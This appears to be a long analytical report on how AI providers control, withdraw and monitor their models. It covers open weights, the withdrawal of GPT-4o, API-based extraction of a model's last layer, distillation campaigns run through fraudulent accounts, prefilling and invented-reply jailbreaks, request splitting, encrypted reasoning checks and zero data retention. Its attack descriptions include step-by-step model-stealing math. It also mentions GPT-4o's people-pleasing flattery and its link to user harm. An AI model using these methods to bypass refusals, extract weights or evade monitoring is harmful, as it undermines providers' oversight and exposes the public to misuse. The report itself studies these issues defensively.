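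Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model itself harder to alter. In one approach, the developer simulates attacks during training and rewards the model for staying safe after them. The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same models, the best defences last several hundred steps of fine-tuning and many fail within dozens. Models that resist tampering for longer tend to lose general knowledge and fluency.

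Casper and colleagues think that sufficient fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make that take more time and money. At present, even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost a few tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training examples, but nobody has established how much of an obstacle that is. For now, a developer shouldn't count on tamper resistance when deciding whether to publish a highly capable model.

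### How strong is the case for openness?

Supporters of open weights make several claims. They hold up to different degrees.

The claim about **outside safety research** is well supported. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's internal workings, alter it and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art model. *Deep Ignorance* depended on open models, using Meta's Llama 3.3 to list technical terms and fine-tuning another as its classifier. It also used Anthropic's Claude, through an API, to write test questions. Shevlane suggested that providers could let academics remotely test the internals of a private model. That would meet part of the need, but the provider would still choose the researchers and the permitted tests.

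Publishing a model's weights lets organisations keep their data private. If a hospital runs the model on its own computers, its patients' records never leave the building. A developer can't offer this privacy without giving up monitoring, because monitoring requires seeing the data. The benefit is smaller for the largest models, since an organisation that can't afford the hardware has to send its data to a host. It may still benefit from choosing among hosts in different countries and under different contracts.

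The evidence that open weights reduce the **concentration of power** is more mixed. Özcan and colleagues noted that the software platform GitHub held nearly 150,000 open projects involving generative AI in 2024, about twice as many as a year before, and that contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America had surged. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledged, because the figures measure activity but not who profits from it. Open weights spread the power to use and adapt a model much more than the power to make one, because training is still very expensive and most developers keep their training data and code private.

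An API can spread access too. OpenAI argued in 2020 that small businesses could use GPT-3 through its API, although they could never have run it themselves. But they could not keep using it against OpenAI's wishes. The strongest argument for open weights is that a company that has downloaded a model doesn't have to fear a price rise, a ban or the provider's bankruptcy. Shevlane responded to the worry about providers' power by suggesting that outside bodies or governments could make the decisions about access. This would take some power away from providers, but users would still need somebody's permission.

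The last claim concerns **marginal risk**, the harm a release adds to what people could already do without it. If similar weights are already public, withholding another set prevents little. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2019, when it counted a small difference in credibility scores as a reason to publish the full GPT-2 model. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version OpenAI had published that August.

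The reasoning is sound for any single step, but it depends on the starting point. The version of GPT-2 published in May had scored 6.07. Measured from there, the full model added 0.84 instead of 0.19. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps can add up to a large change that nobody decided to make. Özcan and colleagues similarly objected that OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss rested on a moving target.

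The choice of comparison matters as much as the starting date. British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated attack on a company's network, a long series of steps ending in data theft. TechInformed reported that K3 got to step 17 on average. The most capable earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had reached step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 was therefore a clear advance for attackers over other open models, but it added nothing to what the private American models could already do.

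The right comparison depends on the attacker. Someone who can misuse a private model without the provider noticing gains little from K3, while someone whom providers would detect and ban gains the full six steps. Providers monitor use to catch the second kind of attacker, so the risk of an open release should usually be measured against other open models. Moonshot did this, at least for hacking, when it compared K3.1 Pro with DeepSeek's model.

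A company's decision to publish a model's weights matters less if another company would have published a similar model anyway. Özcan and colleagues observed that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI would probably have prevented little by keeping gpt-oss private. In such a case, competition limits the remaining safety measures more than any one company's choice does. But competitors also influence each other. In 2019, after OpenAI held back the full GPT-2, other developers held back their versions for several months. Seven years later, more companies in more countries are able to publish, and a single company's example is likely to have less influence.

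### Can a company change its mind?

A company can change its release policy far more easily than it can recall a published copy. OpenAI has reversed its policy twice, with GPT-3 and then with gpt-oss. Meta went from screening applicants for LLaMA to publishing Llama 2 within five months. Neither company needed anyone else's consent. A company can also keep publishing but change what it publishes, as Moonshot did between K3 and K3.1 Pro.

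How much a company gains by withholding its next model's weights depends on how far that model is ahead of those already published. GPT-3 was far more capable than GPT-2, so by keeping it private, OpenAI kept control of capabilities that nobody could download. If Moonshot published K3.1 Pro and then withheld a slightly better successor, attackers would lose little, because they could keep using K3.1 Pro and improve it with fine-tuning and better tools.

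## Did keeping the weights private keep every option open?

Under structured access, a provider that keeps the weights can in principle patch, restrict or withdraw its model at any time. But even when no weights leaked, providers have been limited in what they could take back, because customers come to depend on a model and keep the answers it has given them.

### Withdrawing GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the menu that let users choose older models, including GPT-4o. Software now picked a version of GPT-5 for each prompt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that the change broke some users' workflows and that others cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune (2025) quoted one person who compared the change to "losing a piece of stability, solace, and love".

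OpenAI began reversing the decision the next day, 8 August, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back (Willison, 2025). By 12 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (Willison, 2025). Customers who used GPT-4o through the API had never lost it.

The second removal came six months later, with 15 days' notice. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. OpenAI did not present either removal as a safety measure.

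Because of the delay, OpenAI had to run and maintain an old model for six more months. The harm to users is much harder to estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) noted that GPT-4o was known for pleasing people. When OpenAI restored the model, Futurism was already reporting that some ChatGPT users had fallen into severe mental health crises. Altman told reporters that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even a tenth of 1% would be several hundred thousand people. But these figures don't measure the harm from the delay, because GPT-5 might have harmed some of the same people too, and losing GPT-4o suddenly might have harmed others.

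OpenAI was technically able to withdraw the model, and did so overnight, but it was unwilling to lose the customers who objected. This is awkward for a safety decision because the warmth that users protested losing was closely related to the flattery that worried critics. The more strongly people are attached to a model, the more customers a provider risks losing by withdrawing it, even though the attachment may itself be the reason to withdraw it.

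### How much notice do customers get?

Businesses that build software on a model need time to test a replacement, so providers promise them notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets minimum periods for models in the API:

| Kind of model | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| Specialised variant | 3 months | GPT-5.2 chat version: 8 May to 10 August 2026 |
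| Preview | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 cyber preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |

OpenAI may retire a model sooner if safety or compliance requires it, and then promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. The minimum notice periods therefore allow emergency withdrawals but slow down every ordinary retirement, including that of a model whose safeguards are merely out of date.

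Retiring a model can take more than a year. OpenAI closed the API version of GPT-4o that matched the one in ChatGPT on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left the app. An older version lasted until October, and the two remaining text versions will close on 14 January 2027, 17 months after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The original GPT-5, which was meant to replace GPT-4o, will leave the API a month earlier. Some customers may keep access for longer, because OpenAI offers them dedicated computing capacity on which they can continue to use a retired model.

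Customers can't fully rely on the notice periods either. OpenAI announced the January closure on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Its public list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter notice.

### How token probabilities gave away part of a model

Until 2024, customers of OpenAI's and Google's APIs could request the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and could make chosen tokens more or less likely with a setting called logit bias. Programmers used these features for purposes such as keeping answers in a fixed format. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that an outsider could combine the two features to work out some of the private weights.

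The method depends on the last step of the model's computation. Before that step, the model has condensed the prompt p into a list of h numbers, written g(p). The length of the list, h, is the model's hidden width, which indicates roughly how large the model is. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns the h numbers into one score per token:

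z = W · g(p)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The scores can't vary freely, because a model's vocabulary is much larger than its hidden width. The smallest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096.

A model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two could have a last layer that copies the two hidden numbers as the first two scores and adds them to get the third. The hidden numbers (2, 5) would give the scores (2, 5, 7), and (4, 1) would give (4, 1, 5). Someone who saw only the scores could plot each set as a point in three-dimensional space. All the points would lie on one plane, which has two dimensions, so the hidden width must be two.

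The same reasoning works for a large model. The attacker sends many random prompts and collects the scores. At first, each set of scores points in a new direction. After h sets, every further set is a combination of earlier ones. The attacker can therefore find h by using singular value decomposition to count the independent directions. The same calculation recovers the last layer, apart from an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns.

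No provider returned all the scores, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API showed the log-probabilities of the top five tokens only. The attacker could add a large bias B to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five beside the token that was already the likeliest. For each token i and the likeliest token R, the difference between the original scores is:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

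Here yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that the API returned. The attacker can repeat this with four new tokens at a time to recover as many scores as they want. To find a hidden width of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts and about as many scores for each, which takes roughly a million requests.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. They found the hidden width of a small one, babbage, for $2 and extracted its whole last layer for $12. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the results but asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 Turbo widths. However, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta had independently discovered the same weakness, and they published an estimate of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

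According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies in December. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that used logit bias and log-probabilities together, which made the attack much more expensive but not impossible.

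The damage was small. One layer is a minor part of a model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, whose computations are not simple multiplications. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) later described how to detect a bottleneck one layer further down, but that is still far from copying a model.

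This limit passes the causal test from the discussion of lock-in, because a workable alternative existed and survived competition. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable, and it kept its customers. OpenAI and Google could also correct their choice on their own within months, but they could not have retrieved anything an attacker had already extracted. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data they had extracted, but they did so voluntarily.

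The repair also made it harder for outsiders to check on providers. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that customers can use full probabilities to check whether a provider has quietly changed a model and to identify which model produced an answer. They suggested that providers could regard the leak as a feature, since it makes them more accountable.

### The end of customer fine-tuning

In May 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service in stages:

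- From 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not train another.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start new training on the self-serve platform.

Customers may keep using each fine-tuned model until OpenAI retires the base model from which it came.

OpenAI's stated reason was that customers need fine-tuning less than before. OpenAI told developers in an email, quoted by the software company Tessl, that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* offered another explanation unrelated to safety, guessing that the company wanted to save money.

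Closing the fine-tuning service still affects safety, because customers' fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. OpenAI is taking back customers' power to modify its models. It could do this without anyone's consent, but it chose to take eight months to end new training and longer to withdraw the models customers already had. Customers with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o could also keep using them in the API after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

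A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, wrote that ordinary fine-tuning was by then available only for the GPT-4.1 family. The customer also asked whether the money spent on training would be wasted. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4.1 to shut down on 14 January 2027, so someone who fine-tunes it on the last day before the January fine-tuning deadline will have little more than a week to use the result.

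These customers can't take their models elsewhere because OpenAI holds the weights. But they have their training examples and could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers. OpenAI would then see none of their requests. If many customers did this, the closure would give OpenAI more control over its own models but reduce the share of use that any provider monitors.

### Copying a model through its answers

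Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones. A competitor doesn't need the weights to distil another company's model. It can buy or steal access to the API, send a large number of prompts and train a student on the answers.

Several American companies reported such campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI also reported campaigns that month, according to Lawfare. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, as reported by Constantin (2026),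 in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave these counts:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
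| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Better detection may also explain part of the growth since February. The figures measure traffic rather than how much the student models learned. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up training material it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers.

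Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. His point that distillation is common doesn't address the charge that the companies used fake accounts.

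The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI supported the general accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026. They named six companies and wrote that the copying had gone on since at least late 2024. Some of their details look unreliable. They say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

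Suspending accounts has done little to stop the campaigns. Resellers known as "transfer stations" create accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and mix copying requests with those of ordinary customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it in less than 24 hours.

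Providers can also make the answers less useful to a copier. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its prompts to make Claude write out its reasoning, which is especially valuable for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead, and Anthropic has added a measure called preserved thinking to counter attempts to extract the original reasoning. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

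None of these measures affects a copy that already exists. Distillation produces new weights on the copier's own computers, so once trained, the student keeps working even if the provider bans the accounts, patches the teacher or retires it. The saved answers can also train later students. A student is an imperfect copy, but its owner decides whether it refuses any requests. Anthropic says its safeguards don't carry over to the student, but dangerous abilities may, even if few of the exchanges concern dangerous subjects.

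A company that trains a model on a private model's outputs may also publish the new model's weights. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its open-weight model Kimi K3. If so, anyone can now download some of the ability that Anthropic had kept behind its API. It is unclear how much of K3's ability came from Claude.

Small changes to an API fixed the problem with token probabilities, but they can't fix this one, because a student model learns from the same answers that customers pay for. A provider can make copying slower and more expensive, but anyone who can buy useful answers can train a model on them.

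### What can a provider still take back?

Keeping the weights private lets a provider control how it handles future requests. It can refuse them, answer them with a safer model or stop offering a feature. OpenAI has done all of these without having to retrieve copies of the weights from users. But a provider can't take back earlier answers, and it may hesitate to use its control when doing so would hurt paying customers.

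Providers therefore have most control before a capability goes on general sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it offers only to selected customers. Safeguards on a public model can also help. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to another American company's model and to Claude Opus 4.6, because they judged the safeguards on both weaker. Copiers can also use an older model that a provider keeps running for its customers' convenience, so giving long notice before retiring a model reduces safety even when the newest model is well protected.

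A provider can make a model easier to withdraw by setting the terms before customers depend on it. OpenAI labelled its GPT-5.5 cyber model a preview. The company may retire previews with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises businesses not to rely on them.

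## What could providers not check when the customer held the conversation?

Customers build their software around a provider's request format as well as around particular models. In the format that most of the industry adopted from 2023, the customer keeps the conversation and sends all of it with every new message. The provider can refuse any request, but it can judge the request only by what the customer chose to include.

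### OpenAI's four interfaces

OpenAI's first API, now called Completions, took text and returned a continuation. Programmers who wanted an answer had to write the text so that an answer was likely to come next, for instance by starting with a few questions and their answers.

ChatGPT made this approach look clumsy, and OpenAI replaced it with Chat Completions, which Coffey and Mital say the company built "in a single weekend". Each request was now a list of messages labelled by role, with "system" for the product maker's instructions, "user" for the person typing and "assistant" for the model's replies. Other providers copied the format, and programmers wrote tools that worked with all of these providers.

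Later in 2023 OpenAI released a test version of the Assistants API, which kept the conversation on OpenAI's servers. It never gained wide use, which Coffey and Mital attribute to a design that was limiting and harder to adopt than Chat Completions. The Responses API followed in March 2025 and allows both methods. A customer can send the whole conversation as before, or let OpenAI store it and send only the new message and the identifier of the previous response.

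### What a request leaves out

OpenAI illustrated the customer-held method with a knock-knock joke. The request is addressed to GPT-4o mini and contains three messages: "knock knock," labelled "user"; "Who's there?", labelled "assistant"; and "Orange," labelled "user" again. The model has to write the next reply.

Nothing in this request shows where "Who's there?" came from. The model may have produced it earlier, or the customer may have shortened a longer reply, copied it from a competitor's model or made it up. Customers have good reasons to do all of these. They invent replies to show the model what tone to use, summarise old messages to save tokens, and change models halfway through a conversation.

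Someone who wants harmful help can invent a conversation in which the model has already agreed and answered the first few questions, then ask the next one. A language model predicts what comes next, so a record of compliance tends to make further compliance more likely. In its test report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls these invented replies "full-turn prefill" and measures how often they lead to bad behaviour.

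The provider also can't tell from a request which other requests belong with it. A person could ask for the parts of a harmful program in ten separate, innocent-looking conversations. The provider sees which account sent each request and can compare any texts it has stored, but one account may carry messages from thousands of people, as the online shop's does. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a customer state which of its own customers a request is for. Anthropic can then restrict one person instead of the whole organisation, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The provider still has to trust the customer to label requests correctly.

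Storing conversations on the provider's servers would prevent most forgery but would do much less to stop users from splitting a request into parts, because they could still start a new conversation for each part or open several accounts.

### The end of prefilled replies

Anthropic's API used to let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. The one-letter answer about the Latin for "ant" used this technique. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling as a "powerful technique" for setting the format of an answer, skipping introductions and keeping the model in character.

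Customers could also weaken refusals by prefilling, which meant writing the start of the model's reply themselves. A model usually refuses in its first few words, so a cooperative opening could get it past the point where it would have refused. Anthropic describes prefilling an incomplete reply as more powerful than inventing complete ones.

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled replies, beginning with the Claude 4.6 models. Requests that end with a partial reply now return an error. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, newer models follow instructions well enough that prefilling is no longer needed for most of its old uses. Anthropic did not give safety as the reason for the change. The guide lists avoiding unnecessary refusals among the old uses and says Claude is now better at judging when to refuse.

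The change still removed one method of attack. Anthropic kept prefilling for its automated testing system, and instructed the model grading the tests that behaviour obtained this way no longer gave an opportunity for real misuse. But customers can still insert complete invented replies anywhere earlier in the conversation, and Opus 4.6 resisted those only slightly better than its predecessor.

Some customers found the change abrupt. A developer who writes as ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no warning period, and published a small program that turns a prefilled opening into an instruction. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in a forum post titled *Bug* that sessions with Claude ran for a while and then failed with the same error. The user suspected that Antigravity was sending histories that ended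 with a reply from the model. Nobody had to stop prefilling immediately, though, because older Claude models still accepted prefilled replies.

### Why providers encrypted the reasoning

Models that reason before answering added their reasoning to the conversation. If the customer's software doesn't send it back with the next message, the model has to continue without it. But providers didn't want customers to read it. Coffey and Mital give OpenAI's reasons: raw reasoning may contain errors or harmful material that the final answer would leave out, and it would help competitors.

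OpenAI can keep the reasoning on its own servers between requests, or it can send the customer an encrypted copy that the customer stores and returns but cannot read. Anthropic chose the second method. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its reasoning in full, while Claude 4 models return a readable summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. Anthropic calls each such item a thinking block.

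Encryption let the customer hold the conversation while the provider kept part of it secret. But the server decrypts a thinking block so that the model can use it, and the customer still controlled everything around the block. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to print its decrypted reasoning. People copying Claude by distillation wanted that text.

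### How preserved thinking works

Anthropic responded by making each thinking block valid only in its original conversation. For example, when the online shop reports the result of a refund, it also sends back the thinking block that came with the tool call. The model can use its earlier reasoning if the system prompt, the tools and the shopper's complaint are unchanged, but the check fails if the shop has since changed the refund limit in its system prompt.

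A server can, without storing the conversation, check whether anything before a block was edited. A standard technique is to compute a short fingerprint of everything before the block and seal it inside the block. When the customer sends the block back, the server recomputes the fingerprint from the conversation it has just received. Any edit, even to one character, produces a fingerprint that doesn't match the sealed one.

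Anthropic introduced the rule in stages. From 31 August 2026 it applied to newly created accounts, where Anthropic saw the most copying. It covered Claude Fable 5.1, launched the next day, and then Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as each launched. On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and enforced the rule for every account that used them. Older accounts can still edit conversations on the other four models.

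Blocks are also tied to the model and, for several models, to the account. Anthropic's manual page *Preserved thinking* adds that the API may discard a block if the account that produced it is no longer in good standing. The provider can therefore stop a copier who loses an account from carrying that account's encrypted reasoning over to a new one, which it can't do with ordinary answers.

The check protects the reasoning, but it shows only that the text before a thinking block has not changed since the model produced that block. It doesn't prove that the conversation is genuine. If a customer puts an invented reply in the first request, every later block will match it. A customer can also leave out the thinking blocks and send any history. Customers may also add new material at the end, including a reply from another company's model.

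### What customers had to change

The rule broke software that edited conversations as they grew. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, warned its customers about inserting or deleting messages, replacing older text with summaries, and altering system prompts. It also warned that enforcement varied, because not all the companies that serve Claude on their own clouds had started returning the error. An edit that worked in testing could therefore fail later.

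Anthropic built replacements for the most common edits, and most of them work by adding to the conversation:

| What the customer's software did | What it can do now |
|---|---|
| Replaced old messages with its own summary | Ask the API for a signed summary, which can keep later thinking blocks valid |
| Inserted a reminder for one turn, then deleted it | Add a reminder that expires by itself but stays in the stored history |
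| Rewrote the system prompt | Add a new system message partway through |
| Added or removed tools | Add a message that changes the list of tools |
| Deleted a password or injected text | Delete it, along with every thinking block that came after it |

The last row has a drawback when a customer finds a password or an attacker's instructions in a conversation. The customer ought to remove them, but the model then loses all the reasoning it produced from that point in the conversation onward.

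Customers who need more time can have the API drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error. The response lists the dropped blocks. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because the model may use many more tokens to work things out again. Anthropic also published a prompt that has Claude Code, its programming agent, search a customer's software for edits that would fail.

Many customers already had a financial reason to leave old messages unchanged. Providers store the computation for the opening part of a conversation and charge less when the next request begins with exactly the same text. The September entries in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Fable 5.1 input at $10 per million tokens, or $0.25 if the API can reuse them. Resending a history of 100,000 tokens therefore costs 2.5 cents if it is unchanged and about a dollar if it was edited near the beginning.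 Software written to save money would often have passed the new check without modification.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. It now sends customers encrypted reasoning by default, and its guide to conversations advises those who send it back to preserve the history that produced it. According to OpenAI's notes on GPT-6 Astra, customers can change how hard the model reasons by adding an item to the conversation, without changing the original prompt.

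### Which interfaces could OpenAI withdraw?

OpenAI has found it much easier to withdraw interfaces that stored things for customers than the one that stored nothing:

| Interface | Who kept the material | What OpenAI decided |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants API | OpenAI kept conversations | Notice in August 2025, removal on 26 August 2026 |
| Reusable prompts | OpenAI kept customers' prompt texts | Notice on 3 June 2026, shutdown set for 30 November 2026 |
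| Chat Completions | Customers kept conversations | Support "indefinitely" |

OpenAI could withdraw these features even though customers depend more on a provider that holds their data. Relatively few customers had built on the Assistants API, and OpenAI had designed it and had a replacement ready. Customers with reusable prompts only had to move the text back into their own code, as OpenAI instructed them.

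With Chat Completions, OpenAI would have to disrupt many more programs, including many it has never seen. Its competitors would still accept the same format, so customers could send their requests to them instead of rewriting their software. When the Responses API came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had long worried about an industry copying one company's interface, which that company might change. Several plugins for his own tool depended on that interface. OpenAI's promise removed the immediate danger, but it also committed the company to a format in which customers can write the model's side of the conversation.

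Chat Completions is therefore hard to reverse as a whole. Providers can still change what they accept for each new model, which is how Anthropic ended prefilling and introduced its check. This avoids most of the coordination problem in the example of the 1,001 companies and their message format. A customer exchanges messages with the provider, not with other customers, so it can adapt its own software and benefit from the better model whether or not anyone else does. Tools that connect to many providers have more work to do, since they have to follow each one's rules.

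### Does the provider need to hold the conversation?

In *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*, the programmer Sean Goedecke argued that keeping the conversation on the server has no inherent technical advantage. A provider can reuse earlier computation, and a model can call several tools at once, whichever side keeps the history. In his view, OpenAI created the Responses API because it wanted to hide its models' reasoning, and customers of Chat Completions were getting worse results without that reasoning. He objected less to the secrecy than to OpenAI presenting the new interface as simpler and more flexible when its purpose was to work around that secrecy.

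OpenAI's own figures mostly support Goedecke. Coffey and Mital report that GPT-5 scored 5% better on TAUBench, a test of tool use, when run through the Responses API, and they attribute the whole gain to preserved reasoning. Customers can get the same benefit by sending the encrypted reasoning back themselves, as Goedecke acknowledged in a footnote. He got one detail wrong, writing that Claude returned its reasoning word for word when the Claude 4 models were already returning summaries.

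His argument leaves out a practical advantage of keeping the conversation on the server. An agent that works for hours builds up a very long history, and sending all of it at every step takes time. In October 2026 Anthropic raised its maximum request size from 32 to 128 megabytes. In November it began testing message threads, in which the server keeps the conversation and the customer sends only what is new, so replies start sooner. Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use, so threads are more a convenience than a record. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

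Customers also worry that state they can't read will tie them to one company. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all encrypt their models' reasoning. A customer who changes provider in the middle of a task can pass on the visible text, but the new model has to reconstruct the reasoning. Mozilla.ai cites an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning between steps and automatically condensed long histories.

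Mozilla.ai is developing a competing tool, and the experiment doesn't measure how disruptive it is to change provider. The disruption is small for short tasks, because a customer can finish the current conversation and start the next one elsewhere, but it could be considerable for an agent halfway through a week of work. Reasoning doesn't always transfer between one company's own models either. For example, Opus 5.5 can't use thinking blocks from Fable 5.1, partly because Anthropic restricts moving reasoning from its most advanced models to those with weaker safeguards.

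### Did the format cause the limit?

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so having the customer keep the conversation history was a natural first design. OpenAI didn't have to build storage, customers could send the same list of messages to another company, and the provider could continue a private conversation without keeping it.

Providers could have let customers hold the conversation without taking the model's supposed replies on trust. Websites had for years stored signed data in users' browsers, which let a server detect changes without keeping its own copy. OpenAI could have attached a signature to every reply in 2023. Its servers could then have distinguished genuine replies from unverified ones while still accepting both. The format would have remained simple and private, and customers who moved to another provider could have ignored the signatures.

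Competition probably would not have forced providers to drop an optional signature of this kind, because it required so little of customers. A strict rule against editing would have been riskier in 2023, because customers could have gone to any competitor that accepted edited histories and had few reasons to put up with the inconvenience. Anthropic could impose its rule in 2026 because customers wanted the new models and because it had prepared substitutes for the edits they relied on. It extended the rule to all accounts only in November, and only on its most advanced models, so it is too early to know whether customers will leave over it.

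The weekend design contributed to providers' inability to recognise their own models' replies, because it left the replies unsigned even though a workable way to sign them was known. OpenAI had less reason to sign them then, since its models had no hidden reasoning to protect. The other limit, the difficulty of connecting separate requests, would have arisen under any of the four interfaces, because a person can always start a new conversation or open another account.

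## How did promises to keep no data limit the detection of misuse?

A provider needs some record of earlier requests to notice that a series of harmless-looking requests belongs to one harmful project. Since 2023, providers have promised some business customers that they will keep no such record, an arrangement called zero data retention. It attracted customers whose work involves confidential information. In 2026 Anthropic tried to end it for its most capable models.

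### What does zero data retention cover?

Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves approved customers' text out of the abuse logs it usually keeps for 30 days. In return, it makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's rules, which shifts part of the monitoring to the customers.

Anthropic offers similar terms, which it explains in *API and data retention*. The French provider Mistral does too, but only for stateless requests, according to its *Zero data retention*. Zero retention suits stateless requests because the customer already holds the conversation.

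Banks, hospitals and law firms have particular reasons to want a promise that their data won't be kept. Many work under rules about who may see certain material, such as a client's legal advice, unpublished financial information or reports on a drug's safety. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that a company may have to tell all its own customers and update their contracts if it lets a new supplier hold its data.

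The law doesn't always require zero retention. Anthropic has separate terms for customers covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law. These terms protect patients' records with encryption, access controls and audit logs instead of immediate deletion, and Anthropic tells customers on these terms that they don't also need zero retention.

Promises of zero data retention have exceptions. They don't cover features that have to store something, such as uploaded files. OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate calculations for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating them. It also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation, the company may keep it for up to two years.

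Under zero retention, a provider could still stop a request that looked dangerous by itself, and Anthropic could keep that request as evidence. The policy mainly removed the record of requests that looked harmless, which make up most of what a patient attacker sends.

### Why does some misuse show only across many requests?

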